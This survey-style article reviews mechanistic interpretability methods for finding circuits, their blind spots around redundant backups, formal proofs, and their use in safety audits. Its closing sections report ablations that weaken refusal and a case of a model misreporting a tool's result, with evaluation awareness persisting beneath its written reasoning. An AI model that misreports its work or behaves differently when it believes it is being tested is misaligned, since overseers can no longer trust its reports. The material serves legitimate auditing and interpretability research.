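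Testing nodes instead of edges can also make a badly incomplete set of edges look nearly sufficient. Suppose a search keeps one of a head's 50 outgoing edges. A test that restores the whole head also restores the 49 edges the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this effect in five Pythia models on a copying task. When they kept only the edges that appeared in circuits for every kind of input they tried, accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% across the models. When they let every edge leaving the same components carry the clean signal, it ranged from 51% to 99%. The largest increase, 85 percentage points, was in Pythia-1.4B, the largest model they tested.

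### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi and colleagues replaced informal judgements about scores with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the intact model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from an irrelevant path that the experimenters have added at random.

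The independence test is the most relevant to backups. If a backup omitted from the circuit still performs the task, the intact model and what remains after the circuit is removed will tend to score well on the same prompts, so their scores will vary together. However, the test can detect this only if the scores vary. If both got every answer right, their scores would be constant and therefore statistically independent, despite the backup.

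Shi and colleagues tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

For three of the four circuits from trained transformers, removing the circuit left task-relevant information behind. The exception, the induction circuit, comes from a very small transformer. Passing the independence test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit passes when the test detects no dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses real dependence.

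Failures on minimality also need careful interpretation. In DUPLICATE, no circuit can pass both the minimality and independence tests as long as the scores vary. A circuit with both copies fails minimality because removing either copy changes nothing, and a circuit with only one copy fails independence. Wang and colleagues avoid this conflict by letting the experimenter ablate a component's substitutes before judging whether the component is necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the later-year circuit's without changing faithfulness much. Some of those edges may be useless, but others may belong to backups that a complete circuit should include.

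The published circuits are still not arbitrary, because the IOI and later-year circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of its edges.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether circuit faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models, and compared circuits of equal size found by the same method. For each pair, they measured two things:

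- Circuit faithfulness was the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the model on 100 validation prompts.
- Held-out behaviour was how often the circuit gave the model's own answer on 100 other prompts. (On the later-year task, they instead counted answers that named a later year.)

They always measured held-out behaviour with resampling, which replaces the signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on held-out behaviour. The table gives the share of misranked pairs, followed by the average loss, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit. The Edge-SP method learns a mask over edges.

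| Search method | Score under resampling | Score under mean ablation | Score under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The resampling results are less serious than they look, because a loss of one or two points is only one or two prompts in a hundred, so many of these pairs were nearly tied. KL divergence and answer matching are also different measures, and a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer. Under mean and zero ablation, the score used one kind of ablation and the held-out test used another, so some disagreement was to be expected given how sensitive scores are to the ablation. The large losses for Edge-SP under zero ablation are harder to dismiss.

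Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to "context distortion." Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and this affects some circuits more than others. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts, including some from small models with known circuits. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both validation and held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, so some corrections may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain most of them because they also had to work on held-out prompts.

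These results are about choosing between circuits that run alone. The held-out test also ablates everything outside the circuit, so the results don't show that faithfulness favours circuits without backups. The A1 circuit in DUPLICATE would score 100% on that test. The published IOI circuit scored 99%, although Wang and colleagues had already found sets of heads that affected the circuit and the model very differently when removed.

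### Not unique, not complete, not stable

Researchers have several reasons to distrust a single discovered circuit, and these support different conclusions.

| Conclusion | Evidence for it | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is not unique | Another circuit passes the same tests | No |
| The circuit is not complete | Some further ablation affects the circuit and the model differently | No |
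| The circuit is not stable | The search returns a different circuit on resampled data or with other settings | Yes, if the cause is sampling noise |

A circuit can be incomplete without being unstable or having an equally small alternative. In a weaker version of COMPENSATING, A2 = ½(x − A1), so the backup restores only half of what A1 loses. A1 alone matches the model, while A2 alone gives half the right output, so ACDC would return A1 every time. But ablating A1 leaves the model with half its original output and the circuit with 0, so the circuit is incomplete. Since self-repair in language models is usually partial, this may be a more realistic toy model than the original.

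The clearest evidence that a network's explanation need not be unique comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR and enumerated the candidate explanations. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. They also found that several algorithms could be causally aligned with one network, and that one algorithm could be aligned with different parts of it. Researchers could not choose between explanations that all pass by collecting more data, so they would need further criteria.

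Instability is easier to measure in language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran EAP and its variants on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, and repeated the search on each. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either. Average overlap was about 79% when they generated new prompts and 80% when they paraphrased the old ones, but the paraphrasing average excludes the grammatical agreement task.

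Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of each edge varied across prompts, with a standard deviation that was often about half the mean. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

Changing the settings could matter even more. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration returned 28 edges and another returned 10. The circuits' answers differed from the model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, but their reported overlap of 8.6% works out to only three shared edges. This shows instability and also suggests that the circuit is not unique. The IOI circuits for the same model had between 3 and 12 edges, and their answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts, so their variation is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

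Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-uniqueness but doesn't prove it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 80%. Reporting this overlap would be useful, but it wouldn't detect omitted backups. If ACDC always tests the edges of DUPLICATE in the same order, it returns the same copy every time, so the overlap is 100%.

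### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that differences between circuits are often less important than they look. In their copying task, the model receives a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with three runs for each model in each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control).

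The circuits differed considerably. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands shared about 37% of their edges, and even repeated runs on the same band shared only 38%. But the differences mostly didn't affect what the circuits could do:

- Edges found for only one band improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- In all but the smallest model, adding the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed 99% or more of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuit.
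- In those models, replacing the internal state on one prompt with the state from a prompt in another band made the output follow the second prompt at least 94% of the time.

They also checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt, and kept six models in which ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

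This is a good answer to anyone who infers different mechanisms from different edges, but a less complete account of what each circuit needs. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted from common tokens reached 72% accuracy on rarer ones, while circuits extracted from rarer tokens reached 92% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer tokens being larger. If so, the smaller circuits leave out edges that matter on some inputs.

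The study also doesn't settle whether the circuits omit backups. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest. The different circuits therefore can't be independent copies like those in DUPLICATE, since removing one copy would have left another working. But the circuits share a core of edges, and removing that core could disable any backup that depends on it, as removing P disabled A2. Finding such a backup would require ablating only the later part of a circuit, then comparing the circuit with the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the models contain several independent pathways, and that showing this would take targeted ablations of multiple circuits.

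The paper's explanation for the variation between circuits is that ACDC selects among edges that can substitute for one another. If that is right, each circuit may well omit some of the alternatives, so the circuits could all implement the same mechanism and still all be incomplete.

This also affects how researchers should combine repeated runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This filters out noise, and it raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but it can also filter out substitutes. If three runs on DUPLICATE return A1, A1 and A2, a majority vote keeps only A1, whereas pooling all the edges keeps both copies but also more noise. Neither approach helps with COMPENSATING, where ACDC returns A1 on every run and A2 appears only when someone ablates A1 in the full network.

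## What can be proved about a circuit, and the cost of proving it

The tests described so far cover a finite number of cases, so a circuit that passes them may still fail on an untested prompt or ablation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces some of these tests with proofs. Its methods can prove that a circuit matches its network throughout a continuous range of inputs and, under certain conditions, that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. Neither guarantee rules out that the circuit omits a backup component, but one of the paper's constructions, the blocking set, identifies redundant components.

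### Certifying a match over a range of inputs

Let f_G be the output of the full network and f_C the output of the circuit. For a chosen tolerance δ and a region of inputs Z, Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees:

- An **input-robust** circuit satisfies |f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z, with everything outside the circuit held at a constant such as zero.
- A **patching-robust** circuit satisfies |f_C(x) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ on a given input x, whichever z in Z supplies the activations outside the circuit.

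In their experiments, Z contains every image whose pixels all lie within ε of a given image.

The proofs come from a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given range can produce a forbidden output. Verifiers analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input, then use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. For patching-robustness, the full network and the circuit have separate inputs, and the circuit takes the activations for components outside it from the full network.

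A greedy search like ACDC's was run on four small vision models, once testing each deletion on sample images and once using the verifier. All the resulting circuits were then checked for input-robustness.

| Task | Components | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average size, sampled and verified | Time, sampled and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 50 min |
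| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 3 min |

All the verified circuits were robust, as expected, because the search deletes a component only after certifying the smaller circuit. Robustness usually required only one to three extra components, but this depends on ε. On the digit task, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average verified circuit from 16 to 29 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits remained robust.

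In the patching test, circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust in 33% to 63% of cases. The verified search again reached 100% and took 3 to 90 minutes. These percentages exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of cases on CIFAR-10.

Patching-robustness over a small region is also a limited guarantee, because it tests only small disturbances to the components outside the circuit, not their removal. If Z contained only x, those components would all keep their normal activations, and even an empty circuit would pass.

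### Four grades of minimality

A circuit can match the network and still contain useless components. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, using a toy network that combines six components with XOR:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = 0

Two equal inputs to an XOR cancel, so the network outputs x2. A circuit passes if it also outputs x2 for every combination of inputs.

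| Grade | Requirement for a circuit that passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential to it | {v1, v6} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it fail | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components makes it fail | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit passes | {v1} |

The locally minimal circuit isn't subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which passes alone. (Hadad and colleagues' own example of quasi-minimality, v1 to v5, is in fact locally minimal too, so {v1, v6} separates the grades better.)

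Stronger forms of minimality take more tests to guarantee. For a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n tests. A greedy search that makes repeated passes over the components until it can delete no more finds a locally minimal circuit in at most about n² tests. Neither search is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit.

### How opposing components break the guarantee

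Hadad and colleagues show why with a network that has an opposing pair. For x between 0 and 1, let v1 = v2 = v3 = x and y = v1 − v2 + v3, so the output y is x. Setting v1 or v3 to zero changes the output to 0, and setting v2 to zero changes it to 2x, so a greedy search keeps all three components. But v1 and v2 cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged. Treating this pair as essential is the opposite of the error in DUPLICATE, where single ablations make useful components look unnecessary.

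Monotonicity fails here. It requires that if a circuit passes the test, every larger circuit containing it also passes. The circuit {v3} passes, but adding v1 without v2 makes it fail. Similarly, ablating all of GPT-2 small's heads does less damage than ablating only the IOI circuit. Completeness, as Wang and colleagues define it, isn't monotonic either. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found that removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete.

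If the test is monotonic, a single greedy pass is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it meets three conditions:

1. It requires input-robustness and patching-robustness at the same time.
2. The region that supplies the patches includes the region of inputs.
3. The network's activations are closed under concatenation. If one input produces certain activations in some components, and another input produces certain activations in others, then some input in the patching region must produce both sets together.

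The third condition matters because when a component is added to a circuit, its activation starts to depend on the current input, while components still outside the circuit take theirs from another input. Closure ensures that the test of the smaller circuit already covered this mixture of activations.

This condition is very demanding. In the opposing-pair network, v1 and v2 are always equal, so no input gives v1 = 0 and v2 = 1. If they could vary independently, {v3} would no longer pass, because patched values of v1 and v2 wouldn't always cancel. The stronger test would thus restore monotonicity by rejecting the small circuit, so it wouldn't help the search find that circuit.

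Exact copies violate closure for the same reason. Almost any network with several layers also violates it, because each layer's activations determine the next layer's, so one usually can't combine layer 1 activations from one image with layer 2 activations from another. Hadad and colleagues don't report checking closure in their experiments. A test can still be monotonic without closure, but their theorem then provides no guarantee.

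### A minimal circuit can omit a copy

DUPLICATE shows that even the highest grade of minimality doesn't imply completeness. Suppose the components are A1 and A2, the test sets anything outside the circuit to zero, and a circuit passes if it gives the right output for x = 0 and x = 1. Then {A1}, {A2} and {A1, A2} all pass, and the empty circuit fails. The test is monotonic and {A1} is provably cardinally minimal, but {A1} omits A2, which is a working copy of A1.

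In COMPENSATING, each of the four circuits passes or fails as before. The backup alone, {A2}, is therefore also a cardinally minimal circuit, although A2 outputs zero throughout normal operation. The circuit {A2} matches the network exactly for every real x, so certifying it over a wider range would not expose the problem.

A broad patching test would do better on DUPLICATE. If x is 0 and the patch sets A2 to 1, the circuit {A1} outputs 1 instead of 0 and fails the test, so a circuit must contain both copies to pass. The test doesn't help with COMPENSATING, where patching A2 changes nothing.

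A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes every circuit fail. If the test is monotonic, it is enough to check that removing the group makes the full network fail. The only blocking set in either toy network is {A1, A2}, which reveals the omitted component in both.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a smallest passing circuit is a smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. They use this to search for such a circuit:

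1. Test the removal of single components, then pairs, then triples, up to a chosen size, skipping any group that contains a known blocking set.
2. After each size, find the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set found so far.
3. If that set passes the test as a circuit, it is cardinally minimal. If not, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit.

The final circuit contains only one of the two copies, but the list of blocking sets contains both, so the list is more useful for finding redundancy. A full list would show which ablations preserve the behaviour, because under monotonicity the behaviour fails exactly when an ablation includes a whole blocking set. It would not distinguish a copy from a dormant backup, since the two toy networks have the same list.

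To find n interchangeable copies, the search must also test groups of n components. Hadad and colleagues limited the search on the digit network to groups of up to three neurons. The network's 34 neurons form 6,579 such groups, and testing all of them for one image could take almost four hours, with a limit of 30 seconds per check and 14 checks running in parallel.

### Counting joint ablations

Ordinary ablations on sample prompts are much cheaper than verification, but the number of combinations still grows quickly.

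| Size of group | GPT-2 small's 144 heads | ACDC's 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 32,923 |
| 2 | 10,296 | about 542 million |
| 3 | 487,344 | about 5.9 trillion |

At an assumed rate of 1,000 ablated runs a second, with one prompt per run, testing the head triples would take about eight minutes, the edge pairs six days, and the edge triples nearly 190 years. In a model as small as GPT-2 small, it is therefore realistic to test every pair and triple of heads, but not every triple of edges.

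Even testing every triple of heads would not cover the redundancy already known in the IOI task, which involves at least the eleven name movers and backups. There are about nine quadrillion groups of eleven heads. Mazaheri and colleagues' joint-intervention theorem avoids this growth in the number of tests, but only under a condition that DUPLICATE violates.

### Which questions are hard

A more efficient algorithm might avoid trying every combination. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how far this is possible for multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component. It distinguishes local questions, about one input or a known finite set of inputs, from global questions, about every possible input.

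| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a group of at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a group of at most k neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the ablation of any k or fewer neurons from a given set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
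| Which circuit of any size reproduces the output and has one known essential neuron? | Polynomial time | Open |

No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the size of the network. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a proposed solution is quick to check. For coNP-complete problems, it is instead a counterexample that is quick to check, here a small group of neurons whose ablation changes the output. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems believed to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means considering every input.

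Two of these questions bear directly on redundancy. The third is to find a blocking set, which Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit. The fourth, which they call circuit robustness, is whether the rest of the network can compensate for a loss. Its difficulty depends heavily on the size of H. If H is small, one can test all its subsets, and the running time grows exponentially only with the size of H, not with the size of the network. A shortlist of 20 suspected backups has about a million subsets. Methods such as CoAx are therefore useful for narrowing the search, provided that the shortlist includes the right components.

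The first four questions remain hard even for shallow networks, and the first three are also intractable to approximate under every scheme that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Their results suggest that ACDC, because it runs in polynomial time, is unlikely to solve the general problem of finding a minimal circuit but is well suited to finding a quasi-minimal one. This would help explain why ACDC often returns an informative circuit with superfluous parts.

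These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Training might produce a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the evidence so far points the other way. Local questions that are NP-complete can be translated into standard logic problems, which existing solvers often handle well in practice.

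### Proving performance from an explanation

An alternative is to prove something about the model's performance and use the proof to judge the explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

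The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible sequences. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the model works. For example, they proved that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on others made from the same numbers.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
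|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the computation separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

For anything the explanation doesn't cover, the proof assumes the most damaging values those parts could take, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Unlike using an average or a zero, this can't make an incomplete explanation look better, because the omitted parts can lower the guaranteed accuracy but never raise it. In DUPLICATE, an explanation that covered only A1 could guarantee just 50% accuracy over the two inputs, because when x is 0 the proof would assume that A2 is 1, the worst value it takes on any input. The shortfall would show that something was missing. But in COMPENSATING, A2 is 0 on every input, so its worst value does no harm, and an explanation that omits this backup can still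 guarantee 100% accuracy.

To detect that backup, one would need to try to prove a claim about the ablated network, such as that y is 0 when A1 is set to zero. The proof would fail because A2 takes over.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees about longer computations is that worst-case errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. Many small backups could cause the same problem, because a proof would have to allow for all of them acting in the worst direction at once.

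Later researchers extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group. The paper's own explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did, which is evidence that it left less unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proved how an MLP layer performs its part of modular addition, which earlier analyses had treated as a black box.

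### Guarantees for larger transformers

*BlockCert* (2025) applies a similar idea to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. It replaces the model's blocks with extracted versions and bounds the total error by

Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L_last

where εᵢ is the error in block i and each L is the most by which a later block can magnify a difference in its input. If ten later blocks could each double an error, the bound would grow by a factor of 1,024. A computer has checked the proof of the formula, but the errors put into it are measurements on sample data, and the limits on magnification are partly assumptions. The result is therefore not a guarantee for every input.

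Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove narrower statements about attention, such as that the same tokens keep the highest weights throughout a small region of inputs. Such a proof could confirm that a head's attention pattern is stable, but it could not rule out that another head would take over if someone ablated the first.

Guarantees about the search itself are easier to scale. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that a circuit won't change if someone adds, removes or replaces a few examples in the dataset used to find it. Their procedure wraps around any discovery algorithm:

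1. Delete each example at random with probability p, and run the algorithm on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and estimate how often the algorithm selects each component.
3. Include a component if its selection probability is confidently above a threshold τ, exclude it if its probability of being left out is confidently above τ, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

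The decisions to include or exclude then hold, with 99.9% confidence, for up to r edits to the dataset, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. On GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the base algorithm, the certified circuits matched the best accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits while using 58% fewer edges on the IOI task and 75% fewer on the later-year task.

Anani and colleagues interpret unstable components as artefacts of the dataset, and in image models many of them did respond to irrelevant features, such as the hand next to a watch. But the procedure can also filter out substitutes, as a majority vote over repeated runs can. If an algorithm run on DUPLICATE selects A1 for half of the subsamples and A2 for the other half, each has a selection probability of 0.5, so the procedure abstains on both and returns neither copy. If the algorithm always selects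 A1, the procedure certifies that A1 belongs in the circuit and that A2 doesn't.

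## What a discovered circuit can support in a safety audit

Safety auditors want to know what a model might do, but a discovered circuit only describes how the model responded to particular prompts and ablations. How useful the circuit is depends on what the auditor wants to claim. For each of six claims an auditor might make about a set of components, the table shows how the toy networks can mislead the auditor and what evidence would support the claim. The example for exclusivity adds a component P, which copies x and feeds both A1 and A2.

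| Claim | How it can go wrong | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Participation:** the components take part in the behaviour | Ablating A1 alone changes nothing in either network, so an auditor overlooks it | The behaviour changes when the auditor alters a component, alone or with others held fixed or ablated |
| **Sufficiency:** they are enough to produce the behaviour on these inputs | A2 alone is enough in COMPENSATING, so an auditor mistakes it for the component the network normally uses | The circuit reproduces the behaviour with everything else ablated |
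| **Necessity:** the behaviour needs each of them | Neither network needs A1, because A2 can replace it | The behaviour stops when the auditor ablates any one of them and lets the rest respond |
| **Removal:** ablating all of them removes the behaviour | Ablating a circuit that contains only A1 leaves y at 1 | The behaviour stops when the auditor ablates the whole circuit, including on new prompts |
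| **Exclusivity:** nothing else can produce the behaviour | Ablating P and A1 also cuts off A2's input, so A2 stays hidden | Searches for a replacement find none, even when the auditor ablates only part of the circuit |
| **Absence:** the model has no mechanism for the behaviour | If x is 0 on every test prompt, y is 0 whatever the auditor ablates | A proof that covers every relevant input |

Unless the auditor has a proof, evidence from a discovered circuit applies only to the inputs, type of ablation and combinations of components they tested.

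### Testing the six claims

The easiest claim to support is that a component participates in a behavior. Redundancy often hides a component's effect but rarely creates one, so if changing the component changes the output, that is good evidence that the component matters. However, the auditor should insert a value that the component takes in ordinary use. Setting A2 to 1 in COMPENSATING raises y to 2, but A2 is always 0 in the intact network, so this shows only that A2 could affect y.

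Claiming that a component plays no part requires much more evidence. Ablating A1 while holding A2 at 0 lowers y from 1 to 0 in both networks, revealing an effect that ablating A1 alone misses. But if there were a third copy, it would still produce the output. An auditor can therefore rule out a component's involvement only for the combinations of ablations they have tested.

A high circuit faithfulness score supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient, and redundancy doesn't make that claim false. But the score doesn't show that the model itself works the way the circuit does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of an explanation to match the model's internal activations as well as its output. This standard would reject the A2 circuit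 in COMPENSATING, because A2 outputs 1 instead of its usual 0. It would accept A1 alone, with A2 held at 0, because every activation then matches the intact network, even though that explanation leaves out the backup.

Necessity and removal differ when components are redundant, as they are in DUPLICATE. An auditor who plans to disable a behaviour has to show that ablation removes it. One who plans to detect the behaviour by monitoring a single component needs evidence closer to necessity, since otherwise the behaviour could occur while that component is inactive. In a removal test, the auditor should also check that the ablated model still handles unrelated prompts, because an ablation that wrecks the model will stop any behaviour.

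An auditor needs to search for replacements to show that a circuit is the only one that produces a behavior, using methods such as conditional ablation or blocking sets. Interchangeable copies show up only when the auditor ablates all of them together, so the auditor can usually report only that they found no replacement among groups of up to a certain size.

The hardest claim to support is that a mechanism is absent, because a mechanism can be present without being active on any test prompt. A search may miss it even on prompts that do activate it, as when edge attribution patching scores every edge in DUPLICATE as zero. Even a proof that the model never produces the behaviour on any relevant input would not rule out components that could produce it after an ablation or more training.

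### What happens when researchers remove refusal components

Refusing harmful requests is a useful test case because developers want it to survive tampering. Redundancy makes refusal harder to disable but also harder to audit.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), ablating any one of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left the refusal rate unchanged. This could mean that other heads compensate when one is removed, or that refusal depends mainly on the MLP layers.

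Ablating a group of heads can have a measurable effect. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified heads that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section when a model processes harmful requests. Removing these heads reduced refusal more than removing random ones, which supports the claim that they participate in refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a direction in the model's activity that is shared by refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals of unsafe requests. In all three models tested, ablating the five heads most closely aligned with this direction reduced activity along it more than ablating random heads did. The paper correctly states that this doesn't by itself establish a complete causal circuit.

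A behaviour may also change form when researchers remove components. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divided the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT into components and ablated them at different layers. One ablation at layer 31 cut formal refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 75% of responses. Another 15% were deflections, such as changing the subject, and 10% were neither. An auditor who counted only formal refusals would report a drop of 25 percentage points, although refusals and deflections together fell by only 10. On another category of prompts, an ablation at layer 20 cut formal refusals from 65% to 40% but raised deflections from 35% to 50%.

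*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small fraction of attention heads in reasoning models pushed strongly against refusal. It used a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activity, to measure how individual heads push towards refusal or compliance.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives causal evidence of such opposition. When told to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge with a single letter, Llama-3.1-8B rarely refused, even on questions it otherwise mostly refused. Ablating the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letter raised a measure of refusal probability from under 1% to about 5%. Ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. The increase was smaller in Qwen3-8B, and even in Llama most of the suppression remained, so these heads are at most part of the explanation. An auditor who tested only the multiple-choice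 format could wrongly conclude that the model had no mechanism for refusing these questions. The same mistake could lead an auditor to clear a model of a harmful behaviour that other components were suppressing.

### How developers use internal evidence

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats evidence from a model's internals as one input among several in its safety assessments. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic states that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment by studying a model in isolation. It also considers the model's capabilities, training, similarity to earlier models and behaviour in tests.

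One part of the assessment came close to a circuit analysis. In the same model's system card, Anthropic describes a case where a tool returned 492 for a maths problem, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features associated with deception were active, so researchers computed an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt.

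The graph contained two competing routes. One carried the tool's result and promoted 492, while the other carried an answer the model had already computed while reading the question. The second route was stronger, so Anthropic concluded that the model had not inserted 491 to deceive. However, features related to deception were active after the model wrote the number, and other tests suggested that it then represented its report as misleading. Explaining how a model produced an answer may therefore not show what the model represents about that answer afterwards.

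This graph is evidence that both routes took part in one response. To claim that the precomputed answer was necessary for the misreport, an auditor would need to ablate that route and check whether the model reported 492 instead. They would also need to repeat the test on other problems, because a different route might be responsible there.

Anthropic also inhibited a model's internal representations of being evaluated. Researchers found directions for these representations by comparing activations on prompts that did and didn't indicate a test, then subtracted them from the model's activations. Inhibiting one direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero on three evaluations of more extreme misconduct, including blackmail.

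On the blackmail evaluation, the intervention nearly stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test. But unspoken signs of this awareness remained fairly common when researchers measured them with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An auditor who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that the intervention had removed the awareness.

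This doesn't prove that a backup representation took over. Anthropic kept the intervention weak because stronger versions made the output degenerate, so the original representation may have remained partly active. The measurement may also overcount aware responses, because it classed a response as aware if the oracle's description of any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned an evaluation. If the oracle wrongly flagged 2% of tokens independently, about 64% of unaware responses would be classed as aware.

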